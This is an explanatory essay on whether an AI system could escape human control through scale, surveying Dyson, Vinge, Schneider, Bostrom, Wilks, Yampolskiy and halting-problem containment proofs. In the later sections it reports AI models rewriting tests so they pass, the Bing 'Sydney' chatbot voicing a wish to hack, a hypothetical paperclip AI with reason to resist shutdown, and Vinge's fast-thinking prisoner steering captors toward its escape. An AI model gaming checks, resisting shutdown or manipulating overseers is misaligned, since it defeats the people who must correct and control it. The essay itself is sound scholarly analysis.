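# Can an AI system become uncontrollable through sheer scale of processing?

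## What the claim says and where it comes from

One popular idea about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a computing system could escape human control simply by getting big enough. On this view, a network as large and widespread as Google's might become something like a god, far more intelligent than us and impossible for anyone to turn off. The idea comes more from interviews, essays and science fiction than from research. AI researchers who worry about dangerous machines usually focus on a system's abilities and goals rather than its size.

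The best-known line comes from Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page. When the magazine *Red Herring* asked him over dinner what a perfect search engine would look like, he answered, "It would be the mind of God," as quoted in Willison's weblog post *The mind of God* (2002). Brin added that Page's perfect engine would understand precisely what a person wanted and return "exactly what you need". He was describing good service, and said nothing about power or anyone losing control.

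Before Google went public, comparisons of the company to God were common enough that the search-industry editor Danny Sullivan joked in front of Brin that they set "the expectations kind of high", InformationWeek reported. By Google's twentieth anniversary, the comparison had softened to "like the mind of God", and concern about control had emerged. An essay in The Conversation predicted a technology that anyone could use but that would be "hard for people to control", and cited the film *Ex Machina*, in which an inventor builds an artificial mind from billions of search queries. But the essay still left Google's human leaders to decide how to use this power, so it doesn't quite match the popular claim of an uncontrollable system.

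### Dyson's visit to Google

George Dyson, a historian of technology, developed the idea further. In October 2005 some Google engineers invited him to the company for the sixtieth anniversary of John von Neumann's proposal for a digital computer. In *Turing's Cathedral*, Dyson (2005) recalled one of his hosts saying of the books Google was then digitising, "We are scanning them to be read by an AI." Dyson did not name the host, and the remark shows at most what one employee thought the scans were for.

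Dyson thought Google was building a layer on top of ordinary computers that worked more like a living cell. A conventional computer finds each piece of data by an exact numerical address, so a programmer has to specify where everything is, and one misplaced bit can halt the program. In a cell, a molecule acts on the next matching molecule that comes along, without needing an address. Dyson saw a similarity in search engines because they find things by their content. He thought that once this layer covered the digital world, pieces of code could find other code and act on it without a person specifying where or when.

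The part of the claim about size comes from a remark that Dyson quotes from Irving J. Good, the statistician known for the idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Good told an audience at IBM in 1958 that a machine with random initial wiring, if large enough, "will contain every network that will ever be required". But the machine would still have to find the network it needed. A large enough collection of random letters contains a proof of every provable theorem, but it does not help a mathematician find one. Even Dyson's account relies on more than size, since it needs "very ingenious algorithms" to match Google's stored answers to people's questions.

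Dyson had wondered for thirty years what signs a true AI would give of its existence. The possible signs he listed were an unusual accumulation of wealth, an insatiable demand for raw information, storage space and processing cycles, and a concerted attempt to secure its own uninterrupted power supply. He did not expect the AI to announce itself, since that might start a movement to shut it down. The sign he trusted most was a circle of cheerful, contented, well-nourished people around the machine.

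He conceded that this "remains a non-testable hypothesis, for now". The signs he listed would appear at any prosperous internet company, which collects data, buys storage, processors and electricity, and feeds its staff well. They are consistent with both a hidden mind and a good business plan, as is the absence of an announcement. A test has to examine something on which the two explanations differ, such as whether the company's managers can still switch the machines off.

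### Wells, Brown and a machine that dreams

Dyson's essay draws on H. G. Wells's ideas but alters them slightly. Wells's *World Brain* (1938) collects lectures and papers calling for a permanent World Encyclopaedia. He imagined a clearing house whose editors and summarists would gather knowledge from every university and research institution and publish it in continually revised volumes. He thought the organisation might take the form of a network, and he proposed microfilm for storage. Wells had seen dictators and newspaper proprietors gain more influence than learned people, and he wanted an intellectual authority able to "control and direct our collective life".

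Wells hoped for "a widespread world intelligence conscious of itself", by which he meant an institution that would give people more control over events. When Dyson quotes the passage leading up to this phrase, he cuts the clauses about universities and "an enhanced educational system", and what remains sounds like a machine waking up. Wells did contribute one lasting part of the popular claim, a reason why a widespread system might be hard to stop. In another passage that Dyson quotes, Wells proposes copying the whole record to Peru, China, Iceland and Central Africa as "an insurance against danger and interruption", which he saw as a virtue.

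In Fredric Brown's very short story *Answer* (1954), engineers join the computers of ninety-six billion planets into one machine and ask it a question no single computer has been able to answer, whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." When one of them leaps for the switch, a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky strikes him down and fuses the switch shut. The engineers only connect the computers and don't improve them, which makes the story close to the purest version of the claim that anyone has written. Brown doesn't explain how any of this happens.

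Dyson (2008) returned to Google in a work of fiction, *Engineers' Dreams*. Ed, a 68-year-old engineer who once worked on American air-defence computers, balances the loads between Google's data centres. The air-defence system ran on a million lines of code, near the limit of what anyone could predict from one cycle to the next. Google's network is well past that limit. Nobody can tell which part of it will be "asleep" or "awake" at a given moment, and it does more computing while asleep, when it does not have to wait for search requests. Ed thinks of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which Dyson paraphrases as the rule that a control system must be as complex as whatever it controls. Ed then attaches an old oscilloscope and finds a slow 13-hertz rhythm, which he recognises from a laboratory where he once helped to study the sleep of newborn infants, and he concludes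 that machines "would start to dream first".

Ed can no longer predict the network, but he can still walk down to the basement and clip probes onto the switching nodes, and no character tries to turn anything off. The popular claim gets much of its force from treating a system that nobody fully understands as one that nobody can stop.

### What control means

*Scale of processing* is how much computation a system performs, on how many machines and for how many users. One measure of it is the number of tokens (units of text, each about three quarters of an English word) that Google's models process in a month. *Capability* is what a system can do, measured by the tasks it completes, such as proving a hard theorem. Scale can grow without capability. For example, a manufacturer that sells a billion pocket calculators greatly increases the total amount of computation without increasing what any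 calculator can do.

*Control* is the ability of people to predict, direct and stop a system, and any one of these can fail while the others hold. The owner of a well-trained dog off the lead can call it back or make it stay, but cannot predict what it will chase next. A shopping trolley with a jammed wheel predictably pulls to the left and halts when the shopper lets go, but the shopper cannot steer it. A cyclist whose brakes fail on a hill can still steer and knows where the bicycle is heading, but cannot stop it.

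Other definitions use different criteria. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), leaves out prediction and refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines people as in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a research journal is failing at its own purpose if it receives more fake AI-written submissions than its editors can read.

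*Oversight* is narrower than control. It means that people, or tools acting for them, check what a system does so that someone can correct its errors. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, surveyed definitions of loss of control and found that some refer to control and others to oversight. Either can exist without the other. For example, an auditor may read all of a bank's accounts without having the power to change them, and a factory's owner can close it without ever having inspected it.

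*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts: one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) instead treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and counts a chatbot that gets round a guardrail as technically an instance. Stix and colleagues sort cases by how much harm they do and how hard that harm is to interrupt. Their scale runs from "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain at perhaps great cost, to a "strict" form that is permanent and as severe as human extinction. An AI system that nobody can ever switch off belongs near the strict end, so a misbehaving chatbot is poor evidence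 for such a system.

### Three claims in one

The popular idea combines three claims: that size alone produces a superhuman mind, that size alone makes a system impossible to supervise, and that nobody can stop a widespread system. Each could be true while the others are false. A mindless computer worm can spread beyond its author's power to recall it, and a superhuman mind might run in one building on one power cable. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the general point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such an argument does not automatically support the whole pathway.

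The first version of the claim is that scale alone could produce a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly all fields. The philosopher Susan Schneider has defended a careful, related claim called the Global Brain Argument. Good evidence for this version would be general abilities that appear when people add only machines, connections or users, especially abilities that none of the parts had before. Such evidence is hard to get because engineers who build a bigger system usually improve its design and data too. A network with enormous traffic and no general ability would count against the claim, as would a small system that beats a far larger one across most tasks. If a system grew more capable because AI was redesigning AI, that would support the theory of an intelligence explosion, in which the growth comes from better design rather than size.

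A more modest claim is that a system can operate at too large a scale for people to supervise, whether or not it has a mind. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that fairly limited systems can create difficult control problems "when deployed at sufficient scale". Chin and colleagues list being overwhelmed by too many small disturbances at once as one way of losing control. Suppose, for illustration, that a system gives one harmful answer in every million, and a reviewer can read a thousand answers a day. At a million answers a day, a thousand reviewers can read everything and will find the one harmful answer. At ten billion a day, there are 10,000 harmful answers, and reading everything takes ten million reviewers.

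Sampling partly solves this problem. A random sample of ten million answers will include about ten harmful ones whether the daily total is ten billion or ten trillion, so 10,000 reviewers can still estimate the error rate however large the system grows. They will not find the harmful answers outside the sample, and they may miss problems that no single answer contains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when people deploy AI systems widely, risks can arise unpredictably from interactions. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of systems, from 45 pairs among ten systems to 499,500 among a thousand.

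The obvious remedy is to let machines do the checking. One form of this is scalable oversight, in which less capable systems oversee more capable ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a core gap that nobody has verified whether the overseeing AIs are themselves aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend. The supervision claim gains support if harmful errors go undetected at a rising rate as volume grows while the system's ability stays the same, and loses support if checking keeps pace at a flat or falling cost per answer.

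The claim that people "cannot" stop a widespread system could mean two different things. Copies may keep running somewhere whatever people do, as Wells's duplicated encyclopaedia would. Or people may be able to switch the system off but refuse to, because too much of their lives depends on it. Dyson's 2005 essay closes with this second, gentler possibility, quoting the novelist Simon Ings on machines that overtook us "so fast and so smoothly and so usefully" that only a fool or a prophet would have dared complain. The words "extremely costly or impossible" in the definition of loss of control cover both cases, but each calls for different evidence. Evidence of unreachable copies would be a system that kept running after its owners and the authorities had seriously tried to shut it down. Evidence of dependence would be decisions, preferably on record, to leave a harmful system running because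 of the consequences of shutting it down.

Deliberate shutdowns of very large systems are evidence against the claim. Accidental outages are weaker evidence, because they show that a widespread system can fail but not that the right people can make it fail when they choose.

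## Philosophical arguments: from a worldwide network to a mind nobody controls

In Brown's story, engineers create a god by connecting computers. Nearly forty years later, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented a similar idea to a NASA symposium as a serious forecast. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. People might build an intelligent computer, link their own minds closely to computers, or improve the human brain biologically. The fourth possibility was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

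Vinge's network includes the people who use it, whom he counted as "millions of humanly intelligent agents". One of his examples was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity if the people maintaining them could not have asked each other for help there. People do most of the thinking in this network, which makes its intelligence easier to believe in but also means that most of it is lost when they log off.

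He did not explain how a network would wake up, beyond saying that connections, bandwidth, storage and computer speed were all increasing. He also said the forecast could fail if a single neuron does far more computing than most researchers believed. In that case, the computers of 1993 may have been ten billion times less powerful than a brain, and progress in hardware might stop before they caught up. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever wake up. The internet has grown enormously since then, and computers have acquired general abilities, but these appeared in models that companies trained to have them. Nobody has found a comparable ability in the network that carries the models' answers.

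### Containing an answer and finding it

Good's 1958 remark about a large random machine offers a reason why size alone might be enough, which Vinge's paper does not. If the machine already contains every useful network, nobody has to design one. Dyson took this to mean that a network contains solutions to problems nobody has explicitly defined, and that these solutions are "waiting to be discovered." He compared the process to a child scribbling until something on the page looks like a cat.

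Good was right that a random machine can contain a great deal. Suppose that each unit has an even chance of connecting to each other unit, in each direction. A circuit of ten units has 90 possible connections, so ten units picked in order will match a particular circuit about once in 2<sup>90</sup> tries, or roughly once in 10<sup>27</sup>. There are about that many ways to pick ten units in order from a machine with just over 500 units, so we should expect the machine to contain the circuit about once. Finding the circuit is much harder, because a program that tested a billion selections a second could take about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe.

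A cleverer program could finish in minutes on the same machine. It would assemble the circuit one unit at a time and drop any selection as soon as a connection was wrong. But the program would need to know the wiring in advance, and anyone who knew the wiring could build the circuit directly. Usually people know only what they want a circuit to do, so they need some way to recognize when a circuit is partly correct in order to improve it.

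Training provides this for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM starts out as a huge set of random numbers, and an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts them to reduce the errors in the model's predictions. The success of very large models partly supports Good's view, since a bigger network has room for more useful circuits, but it took training to find those circuits.

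In Dyson's example, somebody also has to notice that the child's scribble looks like a cat. Dyson quotes Alan Turing's view that intellectual activity "consists mainly of various kinds of search". If Turing was right, a machine's intelligence depends on how well it searches. A bigger machine is more likely to contain the answer, but it also has more to search through.

### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

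Schneider's version of the waking network is much more careful than Vinge's. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues from four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one "hyperintelligent" AI exists.
2. At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain, with an integrated, worldwide presence on the internet that includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
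3. People become nodes of this system, both sending it information and receiving feedback from it.
4. If all of this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

She concludes that people who are "wired in" become part of a global brain.

Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" broadly, to cover both superintelligence and what she calls savant systems, which far exceed people at some tasks but have serious deficits at others. Chatbots qualify because they can write a ten-page paper in seconds, even though they invent facts, flatter their users and sometimes behave erratically. She therefore thinks the hyperintelligence premise is already true.

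Schneider thinks people have already become nodes too. A camera that sends pictures of a beach to a network is a one-way node, while someone scrolling through social media is a two-way node, because the algorithm learns from what they do and changes what they see next. This requires only a phone, not a brain implant.

She leaves the global-brain premise open. Her working definition of a global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system that draws on a large amount of internet content and has many of the human brain's capacities, such as memory, attention and prediction. Its nodes include data centres, sensors and people. It must also be a complex adaptive system, meaning its many parts adapt to each other without complete central direction and together behave in ways that are hard to predict from the parts. Economies and flocks of birds are examples.

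The system does not have to be conscious, and Schneider does not claim that the whole internet is such a system. People have the main role in an older theory. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes the World Wide Web as a shared workspace for a planet-wide, brain-like system whose thoughts are the ideas that people develop together. In Schneider's theory, AI does much of the thinking, and an algorithm may be steering the people.

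Schneider's main example is an "Alphabet Global Brain", named after Google's parent company. Gmail, Google Search, Maps and Translate do different jobs, but she describes them as sharing databases and language models and adjusting to one another in real time. Alphabet has a commercial reason to connect them further, and general-purpose AI makes that easier. In this example, people deliberately integrate the services and improve the AI, so the change involves much more than size.

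Her definition allows for both a "leashed in" global brain, which an organisation controls, and an autonomous one, which makes its own decisions, forms goals and acts on them, possibly against its owners' wishes. Alphabet's services currently look more like the leashed kind, since by her account centralised goals and decisions guide their development.

A global brain that people still control satisfies all four premises of the Global Brain Argument. The argument could therefore be sound even if Alphabet's managers could switch the whole system off. To reach the popular claim about an uncontrollable system, Schneider needs a further argument that people could lose control of it.

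### When no one owns the whole system

She offers one in what she calls the megasystem control problem, which she first described with Kyle Kilian. An AI megasystem consists of many connected AI services that behave as one system. Some megasystems belong to a single company, but others could form when the services of rival companies interact. Each company can test and correct its own product, but no company or government has the authority to control the combined system. Schneider compares the usual focus on single models to trying to explain a flock by studying one bird.

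Suppose two online booksellers use pricing programs. One always charges 1% less than its rival, and the other always charges 10% more. Each time both programs update, the prices rise by about 9%, and after a hundred rounds a £20 book costs about £100,000. Both programs are working as intended, and neither seller would have found the problem by testing its own program alone. But either seller can stop the increases by switching its program off.

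Real megasystems have many more parts, and their owners might find some parts very hard to do without. An owner might also refuse to disconnect first, for fear of losing customers to a rival that stayed connected. Still, each part normally has an owner who can disconnect it. The bookselling example therefore supports Schneider's point that interactions can be hard to predict, but it doesn't show that they are impossible to stop.

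Schneider's evidence is suggestive but limited. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek run by OpenAI, teams of AI agents learned to stockpile objects to gain an advantage. This shows that interaction can produce behaviour that nobody specified, but the agents learned it by playing to win, so competition and training explain it better than the number of agents does. Schneider also cites "Sydney", the alter ego of a Microsoft Bing chatbot, which told a reporter in 2023 that it wanted to hack into computers and spread misinformation. Sydney was a single system, and Schneider acknowledges that its erratic behaviour became less frequent after release. Neither case involves several companies' services combining into something with goals of its own.

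In an interview with Eric Markowitz, she called losing control of a megasystem "far more plausible than a single AI going rogue", but gave no estimate of how likely either was. She said the megasystem would be harder to monitor because investigators could not point to a single culprit.

A related difficulty, the network identification problem, is that even specialists may be unable to tell where a megasystem begins and ends, because several networks can use the same app, each doing something different with its data. Some parts may belong to people who keep their involvement secret. Governments may also run what Schneider calls "shadow megasystems", which combine data from public services with secret sources. This makes a shutdown harder, since people cannot disconnect parts they don't know about. It could also make a shutdown more damaging, because an app that one network depends on may also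 serve several harmless ones.

The same problem makes Schneider's theory hard to test. She says she cannot tell whether a global brain already exists, but she expects the global-brain premise to be true within five to ten years, which means between 2030 and 2035, since she finished the paper in January 2025. She mentions that researchers could measure how tightly services are integrated, but does not say how much integration would be enough, so it is hard to know what would prove her wrong in 2035. Her claim about unpredictable interactions is easier to test, since researchers can connect services from different companies and compare their joint behaviour with what each does alone.

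### Faster, more numerous or better

A worldwide system that works as one unit might still not be very intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and people can improve it by adding minds or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice, in the way that human reasoning is beyond other animals.

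The most obvious benefits of more processing are faster work and more workers. In the reading-group post's example of finding a fact on the internet, someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately may find it only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps most when they can divide the job into independent parts, though communicating takes up some of the time they save.

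Science might be the best available test of what adding more minds does. Commenting on the post, Phil Goetz claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances unchanged. Goetz blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others publish.

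Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon, said experiments on it became far more difficult within a few years. This participant also doubted that science would keep up its current pace if we shrank it to its size in the 1700s. I think this second point is stronger, since Goetz's argument seems to imply that we could dismiss most scientists and lose very little. His figures are also weak evidence, because he described the analysis behind them only in a comment. At most they suggest that large groups gain less than we would expect from their size.

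Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the others. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks found this odd. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) asked why a faster mind should become a better one, given that calculators have been extremely fast for decades and nobody considers them intelligent, while human brains are very slow by electronic standards. Vinge had made a similar point by asking whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

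Wilks was equally unimpressed by the size of a system's memory. Bostrom had imagined giving the contents of the Library of Congress to Watson, the IBM system that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and thought the result would be at least weakly superintelligent. Wilks replied that Watson searched its texts with shallow techniques and didn't understand them, so a bigger library would give it more to search without improving its understanding.

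However, although Wilks denies that raw speed makes AI better, he accepts that greater capacity has helped. He says that improvements in AI came from better theories and algorithms "and from increased capacity and processor size". Bigger machines let researchers carry out computations they had previously only imagined, including the deep learning that transformed computer vision.

The two are hard to separate. If training a model would take a thousand years on one computer, a computer a thousand times as fast can do it in a year. The extra speed doesn't improve a finished model, but it lets people train one they couldn't have trained before. Vinge allowed for something like this when he added that a dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

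The history of LLMs since 2019 also counts against a strong reading of Wilks. OpenAI's GPT-2, announced a few months before his lecture, wrote only somewhat coherent sentences. GPT-4, released in 2023, did well on standardised exams. Schneider credits "simply scaling up the size of the systems" with solving problems that researchers had thought were decades away. She also writes that larger systems perform better "especially when combined with architectural improvements", and she told Markowitz that huge datasets, more computing power and an influx of talent had all contributed. On her account, quality improved as models grew, but size was only one of several things that changed.

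All of this concerns the computation used to *train* a model, whereas the popular claim is mostly about the computation spent *using* one, on more machines and for more people. Like the billion pocket calculators, a model does not get better because more people use it. The company may learn from the new users and train a better model, but the improvement then comes from the training.

Extra copies can still help when a model has some chance of solving a problem. If it succeeds once in every hundred attempts, 300 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one solution. If it has no chance, even a billion copies will fail. Something also has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones, which is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with a proof, but hard when the answer is a political strategy or a business plan.

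### From capability to loss of control

If a very large system became superhumanly capable, its owners might still control it, as they control cranes that are far stronger than they are. The standard argument for loss of control therefore has three steps: an AI becomes capable enough to defeat human efforts to stop it, its goals diverge from ours, and it has an opportunity to act on them. The argument fails if any step fails. Even a brilliant system may be harmless if it has no access to the outside world or if its goals match ours.

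A capable AI has the means to get around its owners. The physicist Anthony Aguirre said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that alignment and control are different. Employees, for example, may disagree with their chief executive about politics and much else but still do as they are told. He doubts that people could control a true superintelligence in this way, because its abilities would be too far beyond ours.

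Vinge imagined how speed could create such a gap. In his example, a person is locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so the prisoner has a year to think for every 32 seconds of theirs. He had little doubt that the prisoner could eventually offer "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. But the example assumes that the prisoner has human-level intelligence and wants to escape before any speed is added. The prisoner also has to wait for the captors' slow answers to learn whether a plan is working. Wilks makes a similar point about fast minds in general, that someone who could think at enormous speed would still turn the pages of a telephone directory at the speed of ordinary hands.

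Size most directly increases a system's opportunities, because a system that runs in many places and that many people rely on has more ways to affect the world and is harder to remove. Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI company Conjecture, told Clearer Thinking that companies were building AI deep into infrastructure and daily life, and that hobbyists around the world were running open-source models on their own machines. He concluded that there would be "no shut-off button". His interviewer added that an off-button at 90% of companies would not solve the problem if the other 10% had dangerous systems and no button.

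Leahy's examples include unreachable copies of a system and dependence on it. In both cases, wide use makes the system harder to stop without making it more capable or giving it a reason to resist. Anyone who gains control of the system could also take advantage of its wide use, so a widespread AI with no goals of its own could still be useful to a criminal or a dictator.

Scale gives the least support to the argument's step about goals. Making a system larger may make its goals harder to inspect, but it does not explain why they would differ from ours. Wilks complained that Bostrom never said where a superintelligence's values would come from or why they would be hostile to people. He pointed out that many religions have taught people to worship their creator. He thought it at least as plausible that a superintelligence would feel something similar towards humanity, even if it knew that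 we were less intelligent.

One reply is that an AI can harm people without having hostile goals, just as a builder who drains a marsh can harm the frogs without disliking them. In Bostrom's well-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible ends up using everything on Earth, including people, as raw material. Schneider adds that an AI pursuing certain goals can develop subgoals such as acquiring resources and preserving itself. The paperclip AI can't make paperclips if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if it feels nothing toward them.

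Wilks found the paperclip story wildly implausible, even for a small robot in a garage. He had a point that it assumes a lot. An indifferent AI is dangerous only if it pursues its goal without limit, people stand in the way, and it gives no weight to anything else we care about. An AI that wanted only a thousand paperclips would be a nuisance at worst, although Bostrom worried that it might keep using resources to check the count. The reply shows that an AI need not be hostile to be dangerous, but it doesn't show how likely the dangerous kind of indifference is.

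Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has tried to explain where such goals would come from. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI in training may differ only slightly from what its developers want, but that the difference can become very large once the AI is more capable. His analogy is the human taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to nourishing food and now leads many of us to sweets. He told Yascha Mounk that developers use a procedure that tunes an AI's numbers rather than writing its behaviour directly, and that the resulting systems often act in ways nobody asked for. Some, when given a programming problem, have changed the tests to make them easier to pass.

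This answers part of Wilks's complaint by describing how unwanted goals could arise without anyone choosing them. The rewritten tests are also an example of a system doing something other than what the programmer wanted. But cheating on a test falls far short of resisting shutdown, and we can't infer from the sugar analogy how far an AI's goals would drift. Training could even lend some support to Wilks's guess about gratitude, since LLMs learn from human writing and may pick up human attitudes from it. A bigger model might learn those attitudes more accurately, or become better at imitating them without sharing them, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

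## Mathematical results on whether a larger system can be controlled

Several researchers argue that mathematics rules out a perfect method of inspecting an AI system's program before switching it on and determining whether it is safe. They rely on a 1930s theorem about a simpler question, whether a program will ever finish.

### The halting problem

The *halting problem* is to find one method that can always work out whether a program, given its input, will finish or run for ever. For example, a program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, but one that counts up from ten until it reaches zero runs for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no method can work this out for every program and input.

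Running a program can't always tell us whether it will finish, because a program that is still going after a year might stop the next day. No other method works for every program either. Suppose someone has written a program called Halt that always correctly predicts whether a program will finish. We can then write another program, Contrary, which runs Halt on Contrary's own code. If the result is "finishes", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the result is "runs for ever", Contrary stops. Halt is wrong in both cases, so a program that always predicts correctly can't exist.

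Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, compare Halt to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the entry says, so no entry for that book can be correct.

Computer scientists call a question *undecidable* if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Many cases, such as the countdown, may still be easy.

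### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to argue that nobody can build a perfect safety check for AI. Their proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program called Harm that can examine any other program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running that program would harm people.
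2. Take any program T whose halting we want to know about. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T and then, if T finishes, carries out some action that harms people.
4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and otherwise it never gets as far as the harmful action.
5. Without running HaltHarm, give its code to Harm. The verdict reveals whether T finishes. Since T could be any program, we have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm can't exist.

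To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program that any computer can run, and that it could take at least one action that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every such machine.

Here, "contain" means that the control program must block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, the problem is easy, because a checker can reject everything. A more useful checker would approve only the programs it can prove harmless. It would reject some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one, as long as its definition of harm was right. It would reject HaltHarm, which has a harmful action written into its code.

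The published version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), adds that in the best case we would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". But designers can choose which kind of error to accept. The main drawback of a cautious checker is that it might refuse most of the programs worth running, and Alfonseca and colleagues warn that the most secure containment could make an AI useless.

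### Does size matter to the proof?

The proof does not involve how much computing a system does, and very short programs can be extremely hard to predict. The standard examples are Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape by following a fixed table of rules. A "busy beaver" is the machine that writes the most symbols among those that have the same number of internal states, start with a blank tape and eventually stop.

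Even a small, simple program can be hard to predict. Of the five-state Turing machines that eventually stop, the longest-running has only ten rules and takes 47,176,870 steps. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues reported about 40 five-state machines that nobody had yet proved would run for ever. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024. A sixth state adds only two rules, but the record six-state machine in the 2021 paper runs for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps.

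For any given number of states, some method can determine whether each Turing machine halts, but Tibor Radó showed in 1962 that the method has to become more complicated without limit as the number of states grows. No fixed checker can therefore work for programs of every length. This result concerns the length of the program, not how many machines run it. If Google runs the same program for ten times as many users, the program's length doesn't change, but connecting ten new services may make it longer.

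Another objection is that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with *M* bits of memory has 2<sup>*M*</sup> possible states. If it receives no new input and hasn't stopped after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever. We can therefore find out whether a program ever stops by running it and counting the steps.

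With 20 bits, this takes about a million steps, a trivial number for a computer. With 80 bits, a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers, would need two weeks. With 100 bits, it would need about 40,000 years. Melo and colleagues suggest that around 2<sup>80</sup> is a practical limit. They also point out that checking a computer completely takes a bigger computer, which would also need checking.

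A pocket calculator has more than 100 bits of memory, so checking every possible state by brute force is already impractical. People don't worry about losing control of calculators, because engineers can understand them from their design. Brute-force checking fails for systems far smaller than Google's network, so its failure can't be what sets that network apart from smaller ones.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that perfect certification is impossible even on finite hardware. He uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no general method can check whether a logical statement holds at every finite size, even when we can check it at each size. No general method can therefore give every system a certificate that stays valid however many machines its owner adds. The theorem still allows the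 owner to check a particular system at a particular size, if there is time.

Applying any of these results to shutdown raises a more basic difficulty. The control program in the Alfonseca proof has to decide *before* a program runs whether to allow it, but people control most things by intervening while they are happening. A cook can take a pan of milk off the heat without predicting when it will boil over. Likewise, cutting the power stops a program even if nobody could predict whether it would halt. A rule that stops any program after a million steps also guarantees that it will halt. However, stopping a program doesn't undo harm it has already done, and some harms happen faster than a person can react.

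*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Turing's theorem and Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof to argue that any AI expressive enough for general intelligence will behave unpredictably. Even if this is right, prediction is only one part of control.

Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious about ordinary software than their title suggests. They mention Arthur C. Clarke's story *Dial F for Frankenstein*, in which the world's computers take control of society once the telephone network connects them, much as in Brown's story. They observe that we have since connected billions of computers and are confident, for practical purposes, that a phone app won't start a nuclear war, though we have no proof. They doubt we could reasonably be as confident about a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle this.

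### Yampolskiy's case and a reply

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a broader case that advanced AI can't be controlled. He complains that researchers have put great effort into controlling it without first establishing that this is possible. He defines the problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and concludes that it has no solution. He argues that we can at best have "Safer AI", which he thinks isn't good enough when a single failure could end humanity.

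He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control easier systems. This makes sense when looking for a solution that covers every case, but we can infer little from a failure in the hardest case about the easier ones, which he leaves for later work. He accepts that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is "in every sense fully controllable", and a billion copies would be just as controllable in his sense. The danger in his worst case comes from what the system can do and how it changes, not from how much computing it performs.

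Nobody has proved the control problem solvable, as Yampolskiy points out, or unsolvable. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who distinguished between a mathematical proof of impossibility and "I can't see any way to do that." The undecidability theorems prove that a perfect, universal checker is impossible. Concluding from this that people will lose control of an AI system requires further assumptions about what the system can do and how people will respond.

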